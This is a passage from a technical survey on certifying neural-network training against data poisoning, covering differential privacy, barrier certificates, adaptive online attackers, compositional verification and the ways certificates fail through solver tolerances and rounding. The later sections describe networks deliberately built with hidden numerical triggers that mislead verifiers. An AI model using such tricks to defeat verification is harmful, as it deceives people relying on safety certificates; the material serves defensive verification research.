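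The noise makes the huge batches necessary. Each parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 · C, and over a billion parameters this adds up to a vector of length about 19,400 · C. The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences have a combined length of at most 1,000 · C, even if they all point the same way. With 518,000 sequences, the useful part of the update can exceed the noise. Sinha and colleagues chose the configuration with a method based on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

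The guarantee is a weak limit on poisoning. The group privacy formula gives a δ′ of about 0.008 for ten changed sequences, 0.46 for twelve and 3.4 for thirteen. A δ′ above 1 permits anything, so the published parameters give no protection against changes to thirteen sequences (about 13,000 tokens) out of billions. Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count separately and that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million. Accounting for all the changes together, as privacy profiles allow, would probably give a better limit, but the number of protected sequences would still be tiny compared with the dataset.

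Private training also made the model considerably worse. The table compares VaultGemma with a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. For the last two, Ramesh and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of correct claims.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
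|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because their training recipes also differ. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but is twice as large, and 50.3% of its claims in the science articles were correct.

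Models trained with differential privacy are particularly weak at learning facts. The guarantee means that a few sequences can hardly affect the model, whether they are poisoned or state a rare but useful fact. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

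### Barrier certificates

Engineers use barrier certificates to prove that a controlled system, such as a robot or an aircraft, never enters a dangerous state. Applied to training, a barrier certificate is a function H of the parameters that satisfies three conditions:

H(θ₀) ≤ 0 for every possible starting point θ₀,

H(θ) > 0 for every θ that lacks the desired property P,

H(Uₜ(θ, B′)) ≤ 0 for every θ with H(θ) ≤ 0, every update t and every allowed changed batch B′.

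Every run starts with H ≤ 0, and no allowed update can push H above zero, so the final model also satisfies H ≤ 0 and therefore has property P. This is the same induction as for parameter boxes, except that it uses one fixed set, { θ : H(θ) ≤ 0 }, for all updates. The set can have any shape, and the certificate is valid however long training lasts.

The three-parameter example, in which the boxes grew without limit, shows the benefit. Suppose training starts at zero, and let

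H(θ) = θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² − 0.0075.

The set where H ≤ 0 is a ball of radius 0.0866. For parameters in this ball, an update shrinks their distance from zero to at most 80% of the radius, which is 0.0693, and the data terms add at most 0.01 · √3 = 0.0173. The sum is 0.0866, so no update can move the parameters out of the ball. Each parameter therefore always stays within a range of width 0.173, compared with a true width of 0.13. Finding H was easy because the update is linear and its matrix is known. For a neural network, someone has to find a suitable function of thousands or millions of parameters and then prove the third condition at every point of a curved set.

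Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, replace both steps with sampling. They train a model thousands of times on data with different amounts of poisoning and label each final model as safe or unsafe, depending on how much accuracy it lost. They then train a second neural network to learn a function H that satisfies the three conditions on these samples, and check the conditions on a fresh set of poisoned runs. If a check fails, they reduce the allowed change and try again.

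The models range from small networks to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The attacks change image features but not labels. Some of the results are:

| Data and model | Share of training images changed | Accuracy to be kept | Certified change per image | Largest change that sampled runs withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 100% | 90% | 0.13 in each pixel | 0.14 |
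| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet18 | 90% | 75% | 0.92 in total length | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 20% | 70% | 0.52 in total length | 0.61 |

The MNIST radius is 1,300 times the one Lorenz and colleagues used for *FullCert* on handwritten ones and sevens, but *FullCert*'s guarantee covers every allowed change, while Taheri and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic. With 99.99% confidence, the conditions fail for at most 0.3% to 4.5% of randomly sampled cases, depending on the experiment.

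These percentages follow from the number of fresh samples. If the true share of failures were v, the chance of seeing none in N samples would be (1 − v)^N. With N = 1,800, as in the MNIST experiment, this chance falls below 0.01% once v exceeds about 0.5%. Lowering that 0.5% bound to one in a million would take about 9.2 million samples.

The samples come from specific attack algorithms that change a fixed share of the images, so the guarantee applies only to attacks sampled that way. A worst-case attacker looks for the rare dataset that makes training fail, and that dataset could be among the 0.5% of cases that may violate the conditions. The closeness of the two radii in the table is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is tight. It is also weak because the procedure starts from the largest change that the sampled runs withstood and reduces it only when a check fails.

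The induction also needs the third condition at every update. If each update may violate it with probability 0.5%, the summed failure probabilities reach 100% after 200 updates. The sampled parameters appear to include only the start and end of each run, which leaves the updates in between unchecked. A simpler argument, based only on final accuracy, would give a similar claim without a barrier. If 1,800 fresh poisoned runs all end with the required accuracy, the same formula limits the share of failing runs to about 0.5%.

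The definition of a safe model also causes a problem at the start of training. An untrained digit classifier is right about 10% of the time, but the certificate promises 90% accuracy. The first condition therefore requires H to be at most zero for the untrained model, while the second requires it to be positive. Taheri and colleagues avoid this contradiction by comparing the model with an equally untrained one, so no accuracy has been lost at the start. But safety then depends on time as well as the parameters, while H depends only on the parameters. A function H(θ, t) that has to exclude inaccurate models only after the last update would resolve this.

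A barrier certificate can in principle be as strong as a deterministic certificate for one model, and in the three-parameter example it is. The sampled version is better understood as a systematic stress test, but it works for any architecture and optimizer because it needs only training runs.

### Attackers who respond during training

Some models keep learning after release, for instance from users' ratings. An attacker can then watch the model and choose each poisoned example in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage in this setting. The model receives one example z at a time and updates its parameters from θ to θ′. With a fixed probability q, the example comes from the attacker, who knows the entire history and can choose any point in a bounded set. Otherwise it comes from a fixed distribution of clean data.

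Let ℓ(θ) be the loss that the attacker wants to increase, and let λ be any function of the parameters. Bose and colleagues prove that the long-run average of ℓ is at most

c = the maximum of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ), over all θ and all examples the attacker may choose,

where E is the average over the random choice between clean and poisoned data. They derive this from the duality of linear programs, but for a bounded λ there is a short direct argument. By the definition of c, each update satisfies

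ℓ(θₜ) ≤ c + λ(θₜ) − E[λ(θₜ₊₁)].

Adding these inequalities over T updates and taking averages cancels all the λ terms except the first and the last. Their difference, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows, which leaves c. A condition on a single update therefore limits the average over an arbitrarily long run.

Consider a model that estimates an average by the rule θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z. The clean examples are all 0, and 5% of examples come from an attacker who can choose any value between −1 and 1. The loss is θ², the squared error. With λ(θ) = 7.5θ², the attacker's best choice is a value of size 1 with the same sign as θ, and the expression to maximize becomes

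−0.425θ² + 0.0675|θ| + 0.00375.

Its maximum is 0.0064, so the average squared error cannot exceed this value. The true worst case is 0.005, which the attacker reaches by always sending 1. Adding a suitable multiple of |θ| to λ would make the bound exact.

The hard part is finding a good λ and solving the maximization over all parameters. Bose and colleagues do this with quadratic functions for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, though the classifiers also need McCormick envelopes. They tested classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. None of their attacks raised the loss above the certified bound. They also certified a linear reward model that uses features from a fixed language model to predict how helpful or correct a chatbot's answer is. They leave deep networks to future work.

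Bose and colleagues also use the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularization, which keeps the parameters small. For the digits 1 and 7, for example, they chose these settings on other pairs of digits, because future data is not available when a model learns online. The bound still depends on the distribution of clean data. If that distribution differs from the assumed one or drifts over time, the certificate no longer applies.

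A limit on the long-run average also only weakly constrains the model at any particular moment. In the example, an average squared error of 0.0064 would allow an error of 1 during 0.64% of the updates. A parameter box gives a limit for every moment and also covers adaptive attackers, but it must allow for a poisoned example at every update. It therefore permits any θ between −1 and 1 in the long run. Its limit on the squared error is 1, which is more than 150 times the average that Bose and colleagues' method guarantees.

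## Splitting the verification of trained networks, and what carries over to training

Researchers began verifying trained networks in parts before they began certifying training runs. A trained network's weights are known, so its parts are easier to bound, and these methods have reached much larger networks than training certification has. Assume-guarantee reasoning and Lagrangian decomposition split the network between layers. Branch and bound keeps the network whole and divides the possible inputs or activations into cases.

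### Proving one block of layers at a time

Suppose a network consists of two blocks of layers, N₁ followed by N₂. To prove that every input in a set X leads to an output in a set Y, a verifier can choose a set C of intermediate values and prove two smaller claims:

N₁ maps every point of X into C, and N₂ maps every point of C into Y.

Together they prove the claim about the whole network. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for the second block assumes what the proof for the first block guarantees. It works for any number of blocks. Choosing C is difficult because the first proof fails if C is too small and the second may fail if C is too large.

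The simplest choice is a box computed with IBP or CROWN. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) makes one cut of this kind, so that its specialized hardware only has to handle the second block. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) look for a better set in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. In their worked example, x₁ lies between −2 and 2, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that output y₁ is always greater than y₂. Their tool, CoVeNN, proceeds as follows:

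1. It computes bounds on the two intermediate values, ±5 and ±10. These are valid, but too wide for the second proof.
2. It samples inputs and finds intermediate values only within ±2 and ±4. This box is probably too small, because samples can miss the extremes.
3. It tries a box in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove this box, but the attempt does establish ±4 and ±7.
4. With this tighter box, the proof for the second block succeeds.

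Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on image classifiers (ResNets) and on networks that compress and reconstruct images (VAEs), with 20 properties per network. Each problem had a one-hour limit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table compares CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, the verifier it used for the individual blocks.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Blocks | Solved in blocks | In blocks, without steps 2–4 | Solved undivided |
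|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 10,000 | 1–2 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 113,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 230,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 348,000 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 706,000 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 95 | 45 | 14 |

Another leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 11 of the 140 problems without splitting the networks. Much of CoVeNN's advantage comes from needing less memory. In a separate test on ResNets of increasing depth, both verifiers that worked on whole networks solved every problem up to nine residual blocks and ran out of memory on deeper networks. CoVeNN did not need to split ResNet6, and there it solved as many problems as NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that CoVeNN adds some running time, but it solved far more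 problems within the same time limit. The method is sound but incomplete, since it returns either a proof or "unknown".

### Putting a price on disagreement

Lagrangian decomposition gives each block its own copy of the values that pass between them. The small network from *MIBP-Cert* shows how this works. Its first block computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from inputs between 0 and 2. Its second block computes the output ŷ = g₂ − g₁ from its own copies, where g₁ lies between 0 and 4 and g₂ between 0 and 2. In the real network, g₁ = h₁ and g₂ = h₂. The decomposition drops these two equations and puts a price on each difference instead:

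bound = max over x of [λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂] + max over g of [g₂ − g₁ − λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂].

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the bound is still valid. For any input x, setting g₁ = h₁ and g₂ = h₂ makes the λ terms cancel, so the two brackets add up to the network's output ŷ. Each maximum is at least as large as its bracket at this point, so the sum of the maxima is at least ŷ. This result is called weak duality.

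| λ₁ | λ₂ | First maximum | Second maximum | Bound on ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The true maximum is 0. Setting the Lagrange multipliers to zero gives the interval bound of 2, and better multipliers close the gap. Bad multipliers make the bound too loose to be useful, but it is still valid. A verifier can start with any multipliers, adjust them where the copies differ, and repeat. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cite as advantages that the process can stop at any time with a valid bound and runs well in parallel on graphics processors.

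The first maximum still contains ReLUs, which make exact maximization hard in a large network. Verifiers therefore replace each ReLU with a convex relaxation. In the example, the relaxation only requires h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, and with Lagrange multipliers of −1 and 1 the bound rises from 0 to 1, the same bound CROWN gave. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that methods such as CROWN amount to one particular choice of multipliers, computed in a single backward pass. Lagrangian methods can start from those multipliers and improve them.

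*DeepSplit* (2021) uses a closely related method, operator splitting, to solve a convex relaxation of the whole network to high accuracy. It breaks the relaxation into sub-problems, many of which have closed-form solutions. Operator splitting methods typically add a penalty that grows with the square of the disagreement between copies, which helps the copies agree sooner. If the verifier stops before the copies agree, it can still get a valid bound by putting the current Lagrange multipliers into the formula above.

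In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues split a deep network into many two-layer networks and use zonotopes to describe the values passed between them. Each two-layer problem is still provably hard, so they relax it too.

### Dividing the possibilities into cases

In the same small network, only the ReLU of h₂ is uncertain. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron is active and the output is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most 0. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the neuron is inactive and the output is −(x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 0. Splitting on this one neuron gives the exact maximum of 0. The proof needs both cases because the first does not cover inputs with x₁ < x₂.

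Verifiers repeat this step with branch and bound, the method that general-purpose solvers apply to yes/no variables. They split on an uncertain ReLU or cut an input range in two, and they stop when they have proved every case or found a real counterexample. The cases may overlap, but together they must cover every input being verified. Some researchers now also verify the software that does the splitting. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) proves that when one verifier cuts up an input region, the pieces overlap at most at their boundaries.

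Specialized verifiers are much faster than general-purpose solvers because they use the structure of the network. The implementation by De Palma and colleagues solves several hundred linear problems at once on one graphics processor. It cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete methods.

With k uncertain ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases, or about a trillion for k = 40, so the choice of splits matters. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a policy to choose them, which solved more problems than the built-in rules of the verifier Marabou. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the region each case has to cover. In some instances this removed 96% of the sub-problems.

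### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers performed on the same benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without those problems, the rate is 91%.

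| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
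| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 properties cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and when the changes are small, the verifier can tell whether most ReLUs are active or inactive. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers as a result.

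The designers of several benchmarks removed easy cases, so these rates do not describe typical properties either. A less selective test used six image classifiers whose training had made them easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 test properties (5%) undecided.

### What changes when the weights are unknown

The assume-guarantee rule carries over to training directly. If each block is one update, the sets between blocks are the enclosing sets that certifiers already compute, and the soundness proof is the same induction. CoVeNN's way of finding these sets could carry over too. A certifier could train on a sample of changed datasets, take a slightly larger box around the resulting parameters and try to prove that the next update cannot move them outside it. This might save time, but it cannot produce a smaller box than bounding each update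 exactly. In the three-parameter example, even the tightest box grows by a factor of 1.1 per update, so any attempt to prove a smaller box would fail.

Training also has no good place to cut. CoVeNN looks for cuts that few values cross, because fewer values make the intermediate set simpler. In a training run, all m parameters cross every cut between updates. There are also many more cuts. If each one widened the bounds by 5%, the two cuts in the 110-layer ResNet would widen them by about 10%, and the 999 cuts in a run of 1,000 updates by a factor of about 10²¹.

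Inside each block, training also multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations. Some of the competing verifiers are moving toward handling such products. Ladner and colleagues note, for example, that the latest version of NNV can handle changes to the weights of a finished network. That resembles the forward pass of a training update, but an update also needs the gradients.

Case splitting also works for uncertain weights. In the model with two weights and two training examples, bounding the gradients separately put their average between −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. Halving the range of θ₂ and treating each half as a case narrows the bounds to −1.5 and 1.5, and using four cases narrows them to −1.25 and 1.25. But halving the ranges of 100 weights takes 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Splitting on which examples changed is more promising when the budget is small, because each choice of label flips determines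 the entire run.

The competition also suggests that training certification could benefit from specialized solvers, since the exact methods for training described earlier still use general-purpose ones. The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### A training run with prices between updates

Lagrangian decomposition can replace the boxes between updates as the main link. Let update t start from its own copy φ of the parameters, which should equal the result of update t − 1. Each of these links gets a price vector λₜ with one entry per parameter. For a run of T updates, the bound is

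max of J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T,

where each q comes from a sub-problem with a single update:

q₁ = max of λ₂·U₁(θ₀, B′),

qₜ = max of λₜ₊₁·Uₜ(φ, B′) − λₜ·φ, for the updates in between,

q_T = max of J(U_T(φ, B′)) − λ_T·φ.

Each maximum covers every allowed changed batch B′ and every φ in a box known to contain the parameters reachable before that update. Interval methods can supply these boxes. Without the boxes, some of the maxima could be infinite.

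The proof is the same as for the small network. In a real run, each φ equals the result of the previous update, so the multiplier terms cancel in pairs and only J of the final parameters remains. With all multipliers at zero, only q_T remains and the bound is the one the last box gives by itself, so the best multipliers give a bound at least as tight as the boxes do.

In the three-parameter example, they give a far better bound. Suppose training starts at zero and J is the final value of θ₁. If λ_T is the first row of the update matrix A, (0.5, −0.3, −0.3), and the earlier λₜ are computed backwards with λₜ = Aλₜ₊₁, the parameters φ cancel out of every sub-problem and only the data terms remain. The maxima of the sub-problems, starting from the last update, are 0.01, 0.011, 0.0085, 0.0068 and so on. They add up to less than 0.064 however long the run is, so θ₁ stays within a range of width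 0.13. This is the true width, even though each sub-problem covers just one update. The boxes for the same example grow without limit, so their growth comes from passing on a box after each update, not from splitting the run there.

For a neural network, a natural first choice for λₜ is the sensitivity of J to each parameter before update t, measured on the original data. Automatic differentiation can compute this by working backwards through the run. The parameters φ then cancel only approximately, because the gradient is not linear in them. The remaining error grows with the width of the boxes, so the λₜ would probably help most in short runs or with small changes to the data.

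Using prices also changes the number of sub-problems. For a network with 102 parameters and ten updates, *MIBP-Cert* solves 2,040 problems, and the resulting box can be used for every test prediction. With prices, each prediction needs ten problems per round of price adjustments, or 40,000 problems for 200 predictions and 20 rounds. However, the ten problems in a round can be solved at the same time, whereas a box-based method has to finish one update before starting the next.

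Lagrange multipliers can also enforce the budget n across batches. Suppose ten batches contain different examples, each changed example can raise J by at most 1, and only one example may change in the whole run. A certifier that bounds each batch separately allows ten changes and a rise of 10. Now set the multiplier to 1, subtract it from the total for every change, and add the multiplier times the budget. Each change then adds at most 0 to its batch's bound, so the bound on the total rise is 1, which is exact. The bound is sound because a real run makes at most n changes, so the amount subtracted never exceeds the amount added. If examples return in later passes, their changes also need linked copies and multipliers.

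### Why the sub-problems remain hard

The price vectors remove the links between updates but leave each update as complicated as before. Written out, the first part of qₜ is

λₜ₊₁·φ − (α / |B|) · Σ λₜ₊₁·∇L(f(xᵢ, φ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in B′.

The first term is linear in φ, but the gradients are not. In a network with one hidden layer and squared error, the gradient for an active neuron's input weight w is 2(ŷ − y)·v·x, where v is the neuron's output weight. Since ŷ contains the product v·w·x, the gradient contains v²·w·x². Fixing the Lagrange multipliers does not simplify this expression, because they only scale it by constants. The sub-problem is therefore non-convex, and a hill-climbing search can get stuck below the true maximum.

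Using a local search to estimate a sub-problem's maximum can make the certificate invalid, because the search may return a value that is too low. Suppose J has to stay below zero, all the other maxima add up to −0.5, and the true maximum of the last sub-problem is 0.6. The correct total is 0.1, which doesn't prove that J is below zero. If a local search finds only 0.4, the total appears to be −0.1 and the certifier wrongly concludes that it has a proof. A solver that stops early with a dual bound of 0.7 gives a total of 0.2, which is looser but still a valid upper bound on J. The Lagrange multipliers can be approximate, but each maximum needs an upper bound, for instance from a solver, McCormick envelopes or interval arithmetic.

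Even exact maxima and the best possible multipliers can leave a gap. In the model whose only reachable settings are (0, 1) and (1, 0), multipliers of 1 and 1 serve the same purpose as bounding the extra direction θ₁ + θ₂. But no choice of multipliers can prove that the two parameters always differ by more than 0.5. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between the reachable settings, so its weighted sum under any multipliers is the average of theirs and cannot exceed both.

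None of the methods for certifying network training described so far uses price vectors between updates. The closest tested method is the certificate by Bose and colleagues for models that learn from a stream of data. In it, a single quadratic function λ(θ) serves as the prices for all the links. Their experiments cover only models that are linear in the trained parameters.

A quadratic price can also close the gap in the last example. Let J = 0.5 − |θ₁ − θ₂|, and let the price be −0.75(θ₁ − θ₂)². Both reachable settings have a price of −0.75, and J minus the price is at most 0.5 throughout the box. J is therefore at most −0.25 at the reachable settings, which proves the claim. But for a network with m parameters, a general quadratic price has about m²/2 coefficients, or 50 million for 10,000 parameters.

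## Ways a certificate assembled from parts can be wrong

Every split described so far is sound under the same rule. Each sub-problem must cover everything the real run could do in its part of the training, and it must pass on an outer bound on the results. Let S be the set of values that enter a sub-problem, and let F(s, d) be the result of the real computation from value s and data d. The set S′ that the sub-problem passes on must satisfy

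F(s, d) is in S′ for every s in S and every allowed d.

The induction proof for parameter boxes then covers the whole run. Holding a trained layer constant or dividing the budget n among the batches breaks this rule. An S′ that is too large only makes the certificate less precise, but one that is too small can make it false, and later sub-problems cannot correct the error because they all start from S′.

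A mistake in the constraints can have the same effect. In the big-M encoding of a ReLU, one constraint is z ≤ u − L·(1 − a), where L is negative. If a programmer writes z ≤ u + L·a instead, z must be below u for an active neuron, which contradicts the constraint z ≥ u, and a neuron can be inactive only if u is exactly 0. The solver then finds no dataset that violates the property, but only because almost no dataset satisfies the constraints. A certifier that treats "no solution" as a proof would certify any claim. To catch such errors, one can train on the original data and on a few changed datasets, then check that the recorded values satisfy every constraint. Any violation proves that the constraints are wrong, but the test can miss some errors.

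### Storing a found solution as a bound

A solver that stops early while maximizing a parameter returns the value of the best solution found so far and a dual bound. Only the dual bound may go into a parameter box, because the true maximum may exceed the best value found but cannot exceed the dual bound. Sosnin and colleagues note that in the full-run problem every solution found is a working attack and every dual bound is a sound certificate.

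Take the one-parameter update θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1y, with θ at most 1 and y at most 0.1, so the true maximum of θ′ is 0.91. Suppose the property requires θ′ to stay below 0.9, and the solver times out with a best solution of 0.88 and a dual bound of 0.95. A certifier that stores 0.88 as the upper bound issues a false certificate, while one that stores 0.95 correctly issues none. The error also carries over to the next update. Even an exact solve that starts from 0.88 gives a maximum of 0.802, while a real run can reach 0.829.

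The half-moons results are consistent with the correct choice, because time-outs probably made the seven-update box wider than the five-update one, and storing the best solutions found would tend to make it narrower.

### Solver tolerances

Solvers can stop when the value of the best solution found is close enough to the dual bound, which is a proven limit on the optimum. Sosnin and colleagues count a problem as solved once the solver Gurobi reaches its default gap between the two. This gap does not make the certificate wrong if the certifier stores the dual bound.

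A less visible tolerance affects the dual bound itself. Solvers derive it from multipliers on the constraints, and they compute these multipliers only approximately. In the one-parameter example, the following equation holds for any multiplier λ, because θ′ and 0.9θ + 0.1y are equal:

θ′ = λ(0.9θ + 0.1y) + (1 − λ)θ′.

With λ = 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.91. Suppose the solver returns λ = 0.999999, and the only limit on θ′ known in advance is 1,000. The first term is then at most 0.909999 and the second at most 0.001, so 0.911 is a valid bound. A solver that rounds the leftover 0.000001 to zero drops the second term and reports 0.909999, which is slightly less than the true maximum.

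The missing amount is tiny here because θ′ is small. For a variable that reaches 1,000, the same leftover would make the missing amount 0.001, so adding the solver's tolerance to the reported bound is not always enough. A certifier can avoid this by recomputing the bound from the multipliers with every term included.

Small errors accumulate when solves are linked. In the one-parameter example, each update shrinks differences by 10%, so if every stored upper bound is too low by e, the bound eventually settles 10e too low. If each update shrinks differences by only 0.1%, the bound settles 1,000e too low. If each update enlarges them by 1%, the error after 1,000 updates is about 2 million times e, although the reachable set also grows quickly. Loose boxes often have enough slack to hide such errors, but the most precise methods have the least slack.

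Attackers can exploit solver errors. Zombori and colleagues built a network to cause numerical errors in verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that this network misled three of the eight verifier set-ups that could process it, and explains that only verifiers that use some form of optimization are vulnerable to it.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. The float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in float32, but 1 in the more precise float64. A certifier that computes its bounds in ordinary float32 gets an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the float64 result.

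Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies between the float32 numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so the final interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both results.

Rounding can invalidate certificates for trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the certified region and found false certificates from verifiers that were supposed to be exact.

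*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the certifier from rounding in the network, and shows that a certificate can be wrong even without the first. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computed with exact fractions. Murray altered an MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In float32, however, the large numbers cause rounding errors, and for 24 of the certified images Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the network's answer.

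The same search found no false certificates on the unaltered networks at the usual perturbation sizes, so the danger comes mainly from weights built to deceive. In training certification, the initial weights θ₀ could be deceptive in this way if they come from a model that a stranger published.

Rounding errors can also make a certificate wrong without an attacker. The derivatives of the ReLU and the hinge loss jump, so a rounding error of one ten-millionth can change whether an example contributes to an update. If rounding wrongly puts the bounds on a neuron's input on one side of the jump, the certifier can miss that example's whole contribution.

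### Following the order of a sum

Outward rounding works only if the certifier adds numbers in the same order as the real run. In float32, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is exactly 2 when added from left to right. No step needs rounding, so outward rounding gives an interval from 2 to 2. But a run that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones rounds each one away, so it gets 0 after subtracting 2²⁴.

Szász and colleagues hid triggers of this kind in an MNIST network. On a graphics processor, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time. They ran ten verifier set-ups on several such networks. All ten missed the network that reacts to numerical precision and the hardest order-based network, although none of the eight computing environments in the test triggered the second network.

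Some verifiers model floating-point arithmetic at the level of the program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems, and the results show that they are far from practical use. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 problems, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. In one configuration, PeSCo declared 19 problems safe correctly and 27 incorrectly.

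### What sound rounding costs

In Murray's experiments, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates in float64. In float32, the reduction depended on the method. The table shows the share of test images that were both classified correctly and certified, for Murray's certifier and for GPUPoly, an established verifier.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
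|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

The last column favors GPUPoly, because Murray's modified version leaves out some of the rounding. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances grow through the layers, while Murray's certifier adds a single allowance at the output.

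The interval methods for training would also need an allowance for rounding error at every step. In float32, a standard worst-case rule bounds the rounding error of a sum of k products by about k · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For an image with 784 pixels, all near 1, the allowance in the first layer is almost half the effect of changing every pixel by 0.0001, the amount that *FullCert* certified on MNIST. The allowance is negligible if the training run itself uses float64, but a certifier that computes in float64 must still allow for the rounding in a float32 run.

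### Parallel hardware and data order

Graphics processors split a sum among many small processors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of these operations may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed and data can then end with different parameters, so M(D) is no longer a single model.

The operator can fix the order of operations and have the certifier follow it. Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation is then sound if it also matches the real run's precision and rounding. The certificate applies only to that configuration, and changing the number of images processed at once can change the order, as happened with their MNIST network.

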